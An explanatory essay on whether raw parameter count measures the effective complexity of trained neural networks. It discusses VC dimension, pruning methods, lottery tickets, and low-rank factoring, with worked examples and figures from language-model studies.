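# Whether raw parameter count measures the effective complexity of a trained neural network

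## What a parameter count counts, and what it could fail to measure

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic procedure called training sets their values from examples. The parameter count, d, ranges from a few thousand in a classroom exercise to more than a trillion in some current language models. Developers quote d as the size of a model. Readers easily take it as a measure of how complicated the model is, and that interpretation strengthens an argument from the 1980s that very large programs cannot be trusted. Whether that interpretation is correct depends largely on what "complicated" means, and researchers have defined it in several ways that give values differing by orders of magnitude for the same network.

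### From weights to a total

Most parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix with m rows and n columns holds m × n parameters and converts n input numbers into m outputs, each a weighted sum of all the inputs: yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ. A typical layer applies such a matrix, adds one further parameter (a bias) to each output, and passes the results through a simple fixed function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

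A network's parameter count, d, can be calculated from its architecture. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, trained a small network to sort points in a plane into two classes. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and one output. With the usual biases, the first hidden layer has 2 × 128 + 128 = 384 parameters, the next two have 128 × 128 + 128 = 16,512 each, and the output has 129, for a total of 33,537. This total doesn't depend on what the network learns, so it is the same before training, when the parameter values are random, and afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues trained the network both on classes that a straight line separates and on classes that wind around each other in a spiral, and the total is the same for both.

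Training changes the parameters' values to lower the loss, the average prediction error. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was one half and two bits if it was one quarter. The training program works out, for every parameter at once, which small change would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

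A computer stores each parameter with a finite number of bits, called its precision. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values, and four bits allow sixteen. A parameter count has no definite meaning without the precision, as one of the toy cases below shows.

### Which count?

Some networks have two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of parallel blocks ("experts") and a small router that picks a few of them for each token, leaving the rest unused for that token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, the French developer's page for its largest model, describes one such network, and Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) dates its public preview to 6 October 2026. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active in processing, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado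 em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), which takes the figures from Mistral's technical documentation. The total is about 21 times the active count, and either can correctly be given as the model's parameter count.

Even these figures vary between sources. *Mistral Large 4*, Lautier's article for the French site Mac4Ever on the final release, puts the active count at 52 billion. Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks by then, but such training normally changes the values of parameters, not their number, so the two figures probably rest on different counting conventions. Published counts for its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, also differ. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* both give 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, while Microsoft Azure's *Mistral-Large-3* gives 39 billion out of 673 billion. The active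 and total counts each differ by two billion, as one would expect if one source had left out a separate component, such as the part that processes images.

Nearly all of Large 3's parameters are in its experts. The third-party specification site ApX lists 61 layers, 128 experts, a main width of 7,168 numbers and an expert width of 4,096. In the SwiGLU design that ApX lists, each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 4,096, so it has about 88 million parameters, and 128 experts have 11.3 billion. If all 61 layers had experts, the experts alone would have 688 billion parameters, more than the published total, so a few layers must be ordinary dense layers, for which ApX lists a separate width. In a layer with experts, each token passes through four chosen experts and one shared one, which together have about 440 million parameters, or 4 percent of the layer's expert parameters.

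The right count depends on the purpose. The active count roughly indicates the arithmetic per token. But the active parameters are not a fixed subset: a router can choose four experts out of 128 in about 10.7 million ways at each layer, and a long and varied text will use many different experts. Someone who wants to specify the model's behaviour on all inputs needs all 1.05 trillion parameters. Even that count doesn't determine the number of bits. Lautier reports that Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes in a 4-bit version and 233 gigabytes in a 1-bit version, and that nobody has published a measurement of what the 1-bit version loses. The two files have the same parameter count but average roughly 4.6 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so the labels "4-bit" and "1-bit" are approximate.

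### Why statisticians counted parameters, and why they came to doubt it

The habit of treating d as complexity comes from models where it is reasonable, such as polynomials. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that the polynomial captures a real pattern. Each free coefficient lets the polynomial fit one more point exactly, including its noise, so in models like this the number of coefficients measures how much noise the model can fit.

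In learning theory, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) makes this intuition precise. It is the size of the largest set of points that a family of models can shatter, meaning that the models can produce every possible labelling of the points as plus or minus. For classifiers that separate data with a straight line or flat plane, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters exactly. For networks of ReLU and similar units, Szymanski and colleagues cite a nearly tight upper bound by Bartlett and others from 2019, of order d·L·log d, where d is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. So for ordinary networks, d roughly governs how rich a family of functions the architecture offers. People inferred from this that a bigger and deeper network should be less likely to do well on new data, but Szymanski and colleagues remark that practice shows the opposite.

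In *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998), Peter Bartlett showed that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. For a two-layer network in which the absolute weights at each unit sum to at most A, he bounded the error on new data by an estimate from the training data plus a term that grows like A³√(log n / m), up to further logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs and m the number of training examples. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, which accounts for most of the parameter count. By this measure, a huge network can be simple if its weights are small. Because the result is only an upper bound, and a loose one in practice, it shows that the parameter count need not matter but does not establish which properties of the network do.

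Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) made this doubt hard to ignore. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained standard image-recognition networks on images whose correct labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks learned the random labels essentially perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them, and did no better than guessing on new images. The same architectures trained on the true labels recognised new images well. The parameter count d is identical in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference.

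Neyshabur and others turned findings of this sort into tests, which Szymanski and colleagues quote. A satisfactory measure of complexity should be lower for a network trained on real labels than for one trained on random labels. It should be able to fall as parameters are added, and among networks with no training error it should track performance on new data. The parameter count fails the first two tests by definition, and its record on the third is mixed. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, widened a standard image network step by step on a dataset with a hundred classes, and saw the test loss fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Past the peak, networks with more parameters performed better. But they also point out that convolutional networks, which reuse a small filter across the whole image, have far fewer parameters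 than fully connected ones and can generalise much better. Whether adding parameters helps therefore depends on how they enter the function.

Maddox and colleagues also prove a theorem about why the parameter count misleads. If a linear model has k parameters and n observations, with n smaller than k, and starts with equal uncertainty about every parameter, the data leave that uncertainty unchanged along k − n independent directions in parameter space. With 1,000 parameters and 100 observations, that is 900 directions. However large k becomes, the data can reduce uncertainty along at most min(n, k) independent directions. The proof covers linear models and a close generalisation of them. For deep networks, the researchers rely on experiments, where they also find many directions in which changing the parameters hardly affects the predictions.

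Most of this evidence is about generalisation, or performance on new data. It shows that d does not measure complexity only if we assume that complexity is whatever generalisation depends on. That assumption is natural in statistics but not required. Someone who asks how much a network has memorised, or how long it would take to check, is asking about something else. The random-label experiment even gives them some support for using the count, because it shows how much a network with many parameters can memorise.

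### A million entries with little in them, and one number with a great deal

Two toy cases show that d is neither a floor nor a ceiling for complexity, without any appeal to generalisation.

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can be built like a multiplication table, from a column of 1,000 numbers a₁, a₂, … and a row of 1,000 numbers b₁, b₂, …, with each entry the product Wᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ. As a layer in a network, this matrix would add a million to the parameter count, but only 2,000 numbers determine its entries. It has 1,999 degrees of freedom rather than 2,000, because multiplying the column by any nonzero number and dividing the row by the same number leaves every product unchanged. The layer's behaviour is correspondingly limited, since it reduces any 1,000 inputs to one weighted sum, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and returns the column a multiplied by that sum. Maddox and colleagues mention a still more extreme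 case, a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters, which behaves like a one-parameter model even if it has a billion parameters.

No ordinary training run produces an exact multiplication table, and a random change to a single entry would destroy the pattern. The example shows only that d can exceed the real number of choices by a factor of 500. We would have to measure trained matrices to learn how close they come to it.

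The opposite case is a model with one parameter, ω, which labels a point x plus or minus according to the sign of sin(ωx). This model can fit any labelling of any finite number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. The required value is ω = π(1 + S), where S is the sum of 10ⁱ over every i for which the i-th point is labelled minus. For the labels plus, minus, plus, only the second point contributes, so S = 10² = 100 and ω = 101π. At the three points, ωx is 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and its sine is positive, negative and positive.

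The recipe works for any number of points. At a given point, the terms for later points add multiples of 10π, which are whole turns of the circle and don't affect the sign. The terms for earlier points, together with the leading 1, add less than a ninth of π, too little to change the sign. The point's own term, if there is one, adds π, a half turn that flips the sign. So this family shatters sets of every size, and its VC dimension is infinite with d = 1.

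For k points, ω/π is a whole number with up to k + 1 digits, and each digit except the last records one label, so the single parameter is in effect a list of the answers. If the computer stores ω with b bits, ω can take at most 2ᵇ values and so produce at most 2ᵇ labellings, while k points have 2ᵏ possible labellings. A 16-bit ω can therefore shatter at most 16 points. By the same reasoning, d parameters of b bits each can pick out at most 2 to the power d × b different functions from a given architecture. The weights can therefore specify at most d × b bits, a limit that d alone does not set. At 16 bits per weight, the limit for Mistral Large 4 would be about 17 trillion bits. Most of the dispute is about how far below this limit a trained network lies.

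### Four things that people mean by complexity

In their survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) distinguish expressive capacity from effective complexity. Expressive capacity is the complexity of the most complicated function that an architecture could produce with any setting of its parameters, while effective complexity is that of the function produced by one trained model with its parameters fixed. In their example, the formula ax² + bx + c has quadratic capacity, but with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 it becomes x + 1, so its effective complexity is only linear, although the formula still has three parameters. Hu and colleagues report a series of studies in which the effective complexity of trained deep networks was far lower than their capacity. They conclude that counting trainable parameters is of very limited use for deep networks, which usually have more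 parameters than they need.

"Effective complexity" covers three different things. One is capacity, which is what the architecture could represent. The parameter count d is more closely tied to capacity than to the other two.

A parameter count could fail to measure how much the trained network stores. Hu and colleagues compare an architecture to a container, which may hold more or less knowledge depending on the data. A network that has memorised 50,000 random yes-or-no labels has stored 50,000 bits about its training data, while the same network trained on labels that follow a simple rule may have stored very little.

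Another measure of complexity is the length of the shortest description of the network, or of what it does. This length can be tiny even when the network appears to store a lot. For example, if a network reproduces the first million binary digits of π, counting its correct answers gives a million bits of content, but a program of a few lines can generate all of them. Nobody can in general prove that a given description is the shortest, so in practice every figure for description length is an upper limit.

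The last quantity a parameter count could fail to measure is the number of independent choices that fix the network's behaviour. Szymanski and colleagues note that if every ReLU unit in a network stays in its linear range on all valid inputs, the whole network, however large, is equivalent to a linear model. Their network with 33,537 parameters would then compute a function of two inputs that three numbers describe completely. Writing those numbers with forty bits instead of four would lengthen the description, but the number of choices would still be three.

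Four views about the complexity of trained networks grow out of these meanings, and they give the parameter count very different standing.

- On the view that most parameters are redundant, complexity is what remains after one has removed every weight, and every bit of every weight, whose loss the network can bear with only a small rise in error.
- On the view that the count tracks storage, complexity is the amount of information about the training data that a network can hold, and it grows in step with the number of parameters.
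- On the view that complexity is the length of the shortest adequate description, one adds the bits needed for the model to the bits needed for the data once the model is known, and looks for the smallest sum; classical statistics approximated the first part by a charge of half of log n per parameter for n observations.
- On the view that complexity lies in the shape of the loss around the trained weights, it is the rate at which the region of almost equally good settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss, so that a direction in which the weights can move freely adds nothing.

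The redundancy view and the loss-shape view are both meant to measure the number of independent choices, the first by deleting weights and the second by disturbing them slightly. The parameter count d is central only to the storage view.

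## The view that most parameters are redundant: pruning and lottery tickets

Engineers can set most of the weights in many trained networks to zero and get nearly the same outputs. The redundancy view treats the number of weights that remain as a direct measure of the network's complexity. If removing a weight makes no difference, the weight was not determining any of the network's behaviour, and a count that includes it is too high. On this reasoning, a network that still works after losing nine-tenths of its weights is effectively a tenth of its original size.

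Deleting weights is an experiment on a particular trained network. This gives it a clear advantage over the statistical arguments against d, because it needs no theory of generalisation and no bound that might be loose. The result does depend on how one picks the weights to delete and on the error tolerance ε (the rise in loss that one accepts).

### How to choose the weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values (say the bottom half) to zero, usually followed by further training of the remaining weights to compensate. The share of weights at zero is the network's sparsity. Small weights are a natural target because they tend to add little to the weighted sums they enter, but a weight's contribution also depends on its input. A weight of 0.01 on an input that is typically 1,000 contributes 10 to the sum, while a weight of 1 on an input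 that is typically 0.1 contributes only 0.1.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla addressed this in 1989 with a method they named Optimal Brain Damage. They remarked that some earlier techniques for shrinking networks had implicitly assumed that the number of parameters was the right measure of complexity, and they wanted a better guide to a weight's importance than its size. Their guide was its saliency, an estimate of how much the loss would rise if one deleted it. If one shifts each weight k by a small amount δₖ, the loss changes by approximately

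ΔL ≈ Σₖ gₖδₖ + ½ Σₖ Σⱼ hₖⱼδₖδⱼ

where gₖ is the slope of the loss along weight k, and hₖⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes as weight j moves. The full table of the hₖⱼ is called the Hessian, and its diagonal entries hₖₖ are the curvatures along single weights. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) lists the assumptions that turn this formula into a usable score. Training has converged, so the slopes are zero and the first sum disappears. The weights do not interact, so only the terms with j = k remain. Deleting weight k means δₖ = −wₖ, and the predicted rise in loss is then

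sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²

or half the curvature times the square of the weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 has a saliency of 1, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1, so in this case one should delete the larger weight.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that weights do not interact. Suppose that two weights, both equal to 1, multiply two inputs that are always equal to each other, and that the loss is half the average squared error. If each weight has curvature h, each has a saliency of h/2, so the formula predicts that deleting both will raise the loss by h. The loss actually rises by 2h, because deleting both changes the output twice as much as deleting one, and the loss grows with the square of that change. Yet deleting either weight and doubling the other leaves the loss unchanged. If the weights were 1 and −1 instead, deleting both would also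 leave the loss unchanged, because their contributions already cancel.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, took all these interactions into account. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, gives weight k a saliency of wₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. This is the predicted rise in loss when the weight is deleted and the other weights are adjusted to best compensate, and the method then makes those adjustments. Hassibi and Stork reported that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one of their tests, in which a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output was trained to detect whether exactly one input was on. Optimal Brain Surgeon was better than either of the other methods at identifying which weights could be removed.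 *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) compensates with less computation, without calculating any curvature. Where two units have nearly the same incoming weights, it removes one and adds its outgoing weight to the other's.

A Hessian has d² entries, which is far too many for a large network. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh introduced in 2023, gets round this by working on one layer at a time. Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Model Pruning*, describe it as one-shot pruning with local least-squares reconstruction, which works roughly as follows:

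1. Run a sample of text through the trained model and record the inputs, X, that reach a layer with weight matrix W.
2. Look for a sparse matrix Ŵ whose outputs on those inputs are as close as possible to the original ones, so that the squared difference ‖WX − ŴX‖² is small.
3. Go through the columns of W in order, delete the weights with the lowest Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency, and adjust the weights in later columns to compensate.
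4. Move on to the next layer.

The squared difference in step 2 is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the saliency formula is exact for a single deletion. The Hessian is also only as wide as the layer's input, and all the rows of W share it, so a layer with 4,096 inputs needs one Hessian with about 17 million entries. However, the method preserves each layer's output, which is only a proxy for the loss of the whole model. Wanda, which Wang and colleagues also describe, skips the compensation step and multiplies each weight's absolute value by the typical size of its input.

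### Early results, and how much of them was padding

According to a summary on the programming site CSDN, the main claim of *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989) is that deleting half or more of the weights in a reasonable network can leave a network that works just as well, or better. Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits.

In 2015, Han, Pool and colleagues went much further with image-recognition networks in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained each network, pruned it and retrained the remaining weights. This cut AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million (11 percent of the original) and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million (7.5 percent), with no loss of accuracy in either case. These are still among the best results for the redundancy view.

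These pruning results may reflect the two architectures as much as neural networks in general. In VGG-16, one 25,088 by 4,096 matrix contains 103 million of the 138 million parameters. If that layer had been narrower, the network would have started with far fewer parameters, and there would have been less to prune.

Wang and colleagues tried to determine how many weights can be removed from a network without having to choose a sparsity in advance. They convert the weights' importance scores into shares ωᵢ that add up to 1, and keep the N_eff = 1/Σωᵢ² weights with the largest shares. For ten weights, N_eff is 10 if their scores are equal and 1 if a single weight has the whole score. With this rule they removed between 43 and 62 percent of the weights from four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The loss fell in all four, and in VGG-16 it went from 0.423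 to 0.318 with 59 percent of the weights removed.

The rule depends only on how unequal the scores are. In an untrained matrix of normally distributed random numbers, scored by magnitude, N_eff is about 2/π, or 64 percent, of the entries, so the rule would delete the other 36 percent. The evidence for redundancy here is the measured loss, and N_eff is best treated as a convenient place to stop pruning.

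### Where language models stand

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in a matrix, while structured pruning deletes whole components so that the matrices become smaller. Structured pruning makes a model faster on ordinary hardware, but it is much coarser, since a component may contain both useful and useless weights. *S$^3$* (2026) extends the second-order scores to structured pruning by summing the Optimal Brain Damage saliencies of the weights in a block, and derives the matching compensation rule for Optimal Brain Surgeon.

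Frantar and Alistarh reported that SparseGPT could remove at least half the individual weights in models of around 175 billion parameters with little loss of accuracy. Pruning seems to harm smaller models more. Mozaffari (2026), in *Compression Trinity*, found that halving the size of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by pruning reduced accuracy significantly more than shrinking it fourfold by storing each weight with fewer bits.

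The most detailed recent figures are for structured pruning. In *CoCurve*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pruned six language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters by removing attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and groups of feed-forward units (the parts that process each token separately). They measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 6.4 means the model's predictions are on average as spread out as an even choice among 6.4 tokens. They also averaged accuracy over twelve tasks, mostly multiple choice, on which guessing would score about 31 percent. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after brief retraining.

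| Share of units' parameters removed | Parameters left (billions) | Perplexity, no retraining | Perplexity, retrained | Accuracy (%), no retraining | Accuracy (%), retrained | Accuracy (%), random units removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.03 | 6.4 | – | 65.2 | – | – |
| 20% | 6.63 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 5.93 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| 40% | 5.24 | 59.1 | 16.3 | 41.4 | 49.6 | 47.5 |
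| 50% | 4.53 | 956.4 | 24.2 | 34.5 | 45.3 | 43.2 |

All of these deletions harmed the model. At 20 percent deletion, perplexity doubled, which means an average of one extra bit of loss per token. At 50 percent, the extra loss is about 7.2 bits and accuracy is close to guessing. These figures are for the method Gong and colleagues propose, and most of the rival methods did worse. A bigger model, Mistral-Small-24B, did not tolerate more deletion. Its perplexity rose from 4.7 to 9.0 at 20 percent, 20.5 at 30 percent and 277 at 40 percent.

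The collapse exaggerates how much the removed units contained, though. With half its units removed, the 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 956, and a single pass of retraining over a small set of instructions lowered it to 24. It seems unlikely that so little training could have restored all the information in those units. Much of the damage probably came from a mismatch between the surviving parts, which had adjusted to inputs they no longer received.

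The scores in the last column of the table are low, but I was more surprised by how close they are to the others. After retraining, a model that had lost 20 percent of its units at random scored 56.8, against 57.1 when Gong and colleagues chose the units carefully. At 50 percent, the gap was still only about two points. The model therefore has some redundancy, but not a fixed set of idle units that could be found and removed. Its computation seems to be spread out enough that many different selections do about equally well, though all of them lose some performance.

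### Harmless one at a time

Redundancy makes it hard to infer design content from deletion. Suppose a network computes the same thing in two places, and either copy is enough. Deleting either copy alone does no harm, but deleting both breaks the network. Someone who tests weights one at a time would wrongly conclude that both copies are idle. Together, the two copies contain one copy's worth of design content.

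Gong and colleagues looked for such cases. They divided the 8-billion-parameter Llama into 768 units, ran it once with each unit missing, and recorded how the predictions changed. Removing two units together should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects if their changes point in the same direction, and less if they point in opposite directions. This took 768 interventions, whereas testing every pair would have taken 294,528. They found 87 units that mattered little individually but were strongly coupled to others.

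To check that the coupling was real, they removed strongly coupled units from five models and compared the results with removing weakly coupled units of the same type, size and individual saliency. Removing the strongly coupled units hurt performance more in 19 of 20 groups of tasks, by up to 23.7 percentage points. A list of individually harmless weights can therefore greatly overstate redundancy. A safer measure is the size of the largest set of weights that can be removed together without harm. Nobody can search all the possible sets, so every published figure is only the best that some method found.

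### A pruned model against a small one

If the deleted parameters were redundant, a pruned model should be about as good as its parent and better than a model that was small from the start. Gong and colleagues also compared a pruned model with a small one. They removed 20 percent of the units from Mistral-Small-24B, which left 19.11 billion parameters, then retrained it and stored its weights in 4 bits. It scored 63.5 percent on the twelve tasks and used 12.1 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Mistral-7B, with 7.25 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, scored 61.8 percent and used 14.2 gigabytes. They conclude that pruning can keep useful capacity from a larger parent and give better quality in less memory.

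Their appendix, however, reports that Mistral-7B in 4 bits scored 61.7 percent and needed 4.5 gigabytes. At equal precision, the pruned model scored only 1.8 points higher, with 2.6 times as many parameters and 2.7 times the memory. Its score was also clearly lower than the 66.7 percent its unpruned parent reached in 16-bit form.

Mistral-7B is older and the two models were trained differently, so size may not account for the whole difference. Still, training a small model looks like a strong alternative to cutting down a large one. Mozaffari reports one contrary result, in which a method that combines pruning, fewer bits per weight and small corrective matrices beat uncompressed models by 0.6 percent at equal parameter budgets.

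As a measure of complexity, the number of parameters left after pruning therefore has some of the same faults as d. A network with 19 billion remaining parameters and one with 7 billion can perform almost equally well on the same tasks, so the behaviour does not require every remaining parameter to be chosen independently.

### Lottery tickets

Pruning a finished network leaves open whether the small network could have learned the task without the large one. In work that they first released in 2018, Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large untrained network already contains small subnetworks that could have learned the task alone. They called these winning tickets, since the random starting values of their weights happen to be lucky ones. The claim is known as the lottery ticket hypothesis, and the procedure for finding a ticket is:

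1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of the weights with the smallest magnitudes. The list of survivors is the mask.
4. Rewind, which means resetting each surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the survivors alone, and repeat from step 3 for a sparser ticket.

In small image classifiers, Frankle and Carbin found tickets that had less than 10 to 20 percent of the original weights and trained to the full network's accuracy.

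Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the procedure on three image classifiers using CIFAR-10. They mainly studied networks that store a range of values for each weight, but they also tested ordinary networks. They deleted 20 percent of the remaining weights in each round, which left about 11 percent after ten rounds and about 1.2 percent after twenty. In almost all cases the tickets matched the full network until about 90 percent of the weights had been deleted, and accuracy fell at the sparsest levels. The decline was more gradual for ResNet-18, one of the three classifiers.

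The original procedure rewinds the remaining weights to their values at the start of training, which worked poorly for larger networks. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) recounts that later work got better results by rewinding to a point slightly after the start. This weakens the idea that tickets work because of lucky starting values. If a ticket only works after the whole network has trained for a while, the weights that pruning later deletes have already helped move the remaining weights to good values.

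Bebchuk and Shavit also asked what a ticket preserves. They trained networks small enough to interpret, with 16 or 32 hidden units in most examples, to decide whether a logical formula was true. The formula was true if any of its clauses was satisfied, and each clause required four inputs to be on. A hidden unit can detect a clause by giving positive weight to all of the clause's four inputs, and these patterns are directly visible after a suitable change of coordinates.

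In the run described in most detail, the full network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Keeping only the largest 25 percent of its trained weights cut this to 0.725. Resetting those weights to their random starting values raised it to 0.856, and retraining then raised it to 0.963. The units that ended up detecting a given clause were often different in the two trained networks. So the ticket preserved starting values that were already close to a workable arrangement, rather than particular weights in particular roles, and training could reach any of several solutions from there.

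Bebchuk and Shavit caution that the result may not hold more widely, comparing it to a cancer cure that works in mice. If it does, a ticket's weight count measures how many weights training needed to build a solution, which may be more than are needed to specify it.

### The mask is information too

A sparse network is more than a list of surviving weights, because one also has to say where they go. If a share p of the weights survives, and the mask has no pattern that one could exploit, recording it takes

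H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per original weight. For p = 0.1 this is 0.47 bits. Keeping 10 percent of 16-bit weights costs 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 bits per original weight for the values, so the total is 2.07 bits. The saving is 16/2.07, or 7.7-fold, and not the tenfold that the weight count suggests.

The mask takes up a larger share of the storage when the weights are stored in fewer bits. With 4-bit weights, the surviving values take 0.4 bits per original weight, less than the mask does, and the total saving is 4.6-fold. Masks from real networks may compress somewhat further, because the share of weights kept varies between layers. Kuhn and colleagues found that pruning removed a larger share of the weights in deeper layers. In structured pruning, the mask takes almost no space. A mask over Gong and colleagues' 768 units takes at most 768 bits, for a model with billions of parameters.

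In the extreme case, everything the network learns is in the mask. In 2019, Zhou and others found that a mask over untrained random weights can give a network that performs far better than chance. Later work built on this by searching for good masks without training any weights. This is the strong form of the lottery ticket idea. The jump to 0.856 in Bebchuk and Shavit's small network is an example of the effect because it came from masking the starting values, although they got that mask from a trained network.

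In a network of 10 million random weights with a mask that keeps half of them, all the learned information is in the mask, which can take up to 10 million bits to write down. The weight values contain almost no information, because a short program with a fixed random seed can regenerate them. The zeros are as much a part of the design as the surviving weights, since restoring the deleted weights would destroy the network's behaviour. The redundancy view would miss this by counting only the 5 million surviving parameters and treating the rest as idle.

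It therefore matters whether a weight had to be absent or could also have been present. In ordinary pruning of a trained network, the network already worked with the weight present. This leaves many masks to choose from, and the 0.47 bits specify one of them, which may be more information than the behaviour requires. If a random mask would work just as well, a random seed can replace the whole list of positions.

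### Random tickets in reinforcement learning

Something similar happens when developers adjust a model after its main training. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They trained a randomly chosen 1 percent of the weights and kept the rest fixed. In models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this matched or beat training all the weights on mathematics and sorting tasks.

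They tried 20 random masks, and nearly all succeeded. Any two masks overlapped by about 0.5 percent (the weights in both, divided by the weights in either), as expected by chance. The low overlap therefore follows from choosing the masks at random, and the finding is that so many unrelated selections work. Results held up with as few as about 0.05 percent of the weights, or roughly 250,000 in the smaller model, but became much worse at 0.01 percent. Training also failed more often with masks than without.

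Adewuyi and colleagues explain this by saying that each step of such training can change the model's behaviour in only a small number of directions, so almost any large enough set of weights can produce the change. They estimated about 44 directions for the smaller model. This explanation fits the general pattern but not the location of the limit, since performance was already falling with about 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

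This result shows that the change made by this stage of training has a short description. For the smaller model, 250,000 numbers of 16 bits each, plus a random seed for the mask, come to about 4 million bits, while the weights take up nearly 8 billion. A model can therefore become noticeably better at mathematics with very little added to its specification. The experiment does not suggest that the 99 percent of weights outside the mask could be deleted. They are frozen at their trained values, and the model uses them on every token.

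### Weights that only training needs

Random masks perform much worse when a network has to learn from scratch. Adewuyi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Chen and others in which random masks failed on image tasks where masks from repeated pruning succeeded. Repeated pruning also needs the full network. To reach a ticket with about 11 percent of the weights, Kuhn and colleagues had to train ten times before training the ticket itself.

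Hassibi, Stork and colleagues warned as early as 1993 that retraining a heavily pruned network may give worse results. This suggests that surplus weights could be useful during training even if the trained network does not need them.

In Bebchuk and Shavit's networks, a unit that detects a clause needs positive weights on four particular inputs. If the signs start out random, a given unit has a 1 in 16 chance of having the right ones. The chance that at least one unit does is about 40 percent with 8 units and about 98 percent with 64. A wider network therefore starts with more candidates. Training then strengthens some candidates and discards others, and in these networks it discarded more of them on units that were already detecting several clauses.

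If large networks generally work like this, developers need all d weights to train a network, but d overstates how many weights its finished behaviour depends on. I think this is the best version of the redundancy view, and the image classifiers support it well. The support is weaker for language models, because even the best structured method that Gong and colleagues tested could not remove a fifth of the units without a clear loss.

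## The view that most parameters are redundant: low rank and quantization

Pruning cannot find every kind of redundancy. In the million-entry multiplication table described earlier, a pruning method might find no entry that is safe to delete, yet 1,999 numbers determine the whole matrix because its entries are related to one another. Digits within each weight can also be redundant, if small changes to the weight don't affect the network's outputs. Engineers look for the first kind of redundancy by factoring weight matrices, and for the second by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. In language models, factoring has uncovered much less redundancy than quantization has.

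### Singular values and truncation

Any matrix W equals a sum of multiplication tables:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a column u times a row vᵀ, scaled by a positive number σ called a singular value. The columns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the rows. The terms are ordered from largest singular value to smallest, and the number of terms is the rank of the matrix. This sum is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, of W.

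Truncation keeps only the first r terms. No other matrix of rank r is closer to W, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 127, and keeping the first two terms gives a squared error of 2, or 1.6 percent of that total.

An m by n matrix truncated to rank r can be stored as two thinner matrices, m by r and r by n, which together hold r(m + n) numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its factors at rank 512 have 4.2 million. Above rank mn/(m + n), which is 2,048 here, the factors hold more numbers than the original matrix. *LRCC* (2026) gives the same limit for saving arithmetic, because a full matrix takes about 2mn operations per token and the two factors take about 2r(m + n).

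That limit comes from the storage format. As the rank falls, the matrix becomes simpler well before factoring it saves space. Multiplying the first factor by any invertible r by r matrix, and the second by its inverse, leaves their product unchanged. A matrix of rank r therefore has r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom, which gives the earlier figure of 1,999 for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 1. At rank 2,048, the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 12.6 million degrees of freedom, a quarter fewer than at full rank, although factoring it saves no space.

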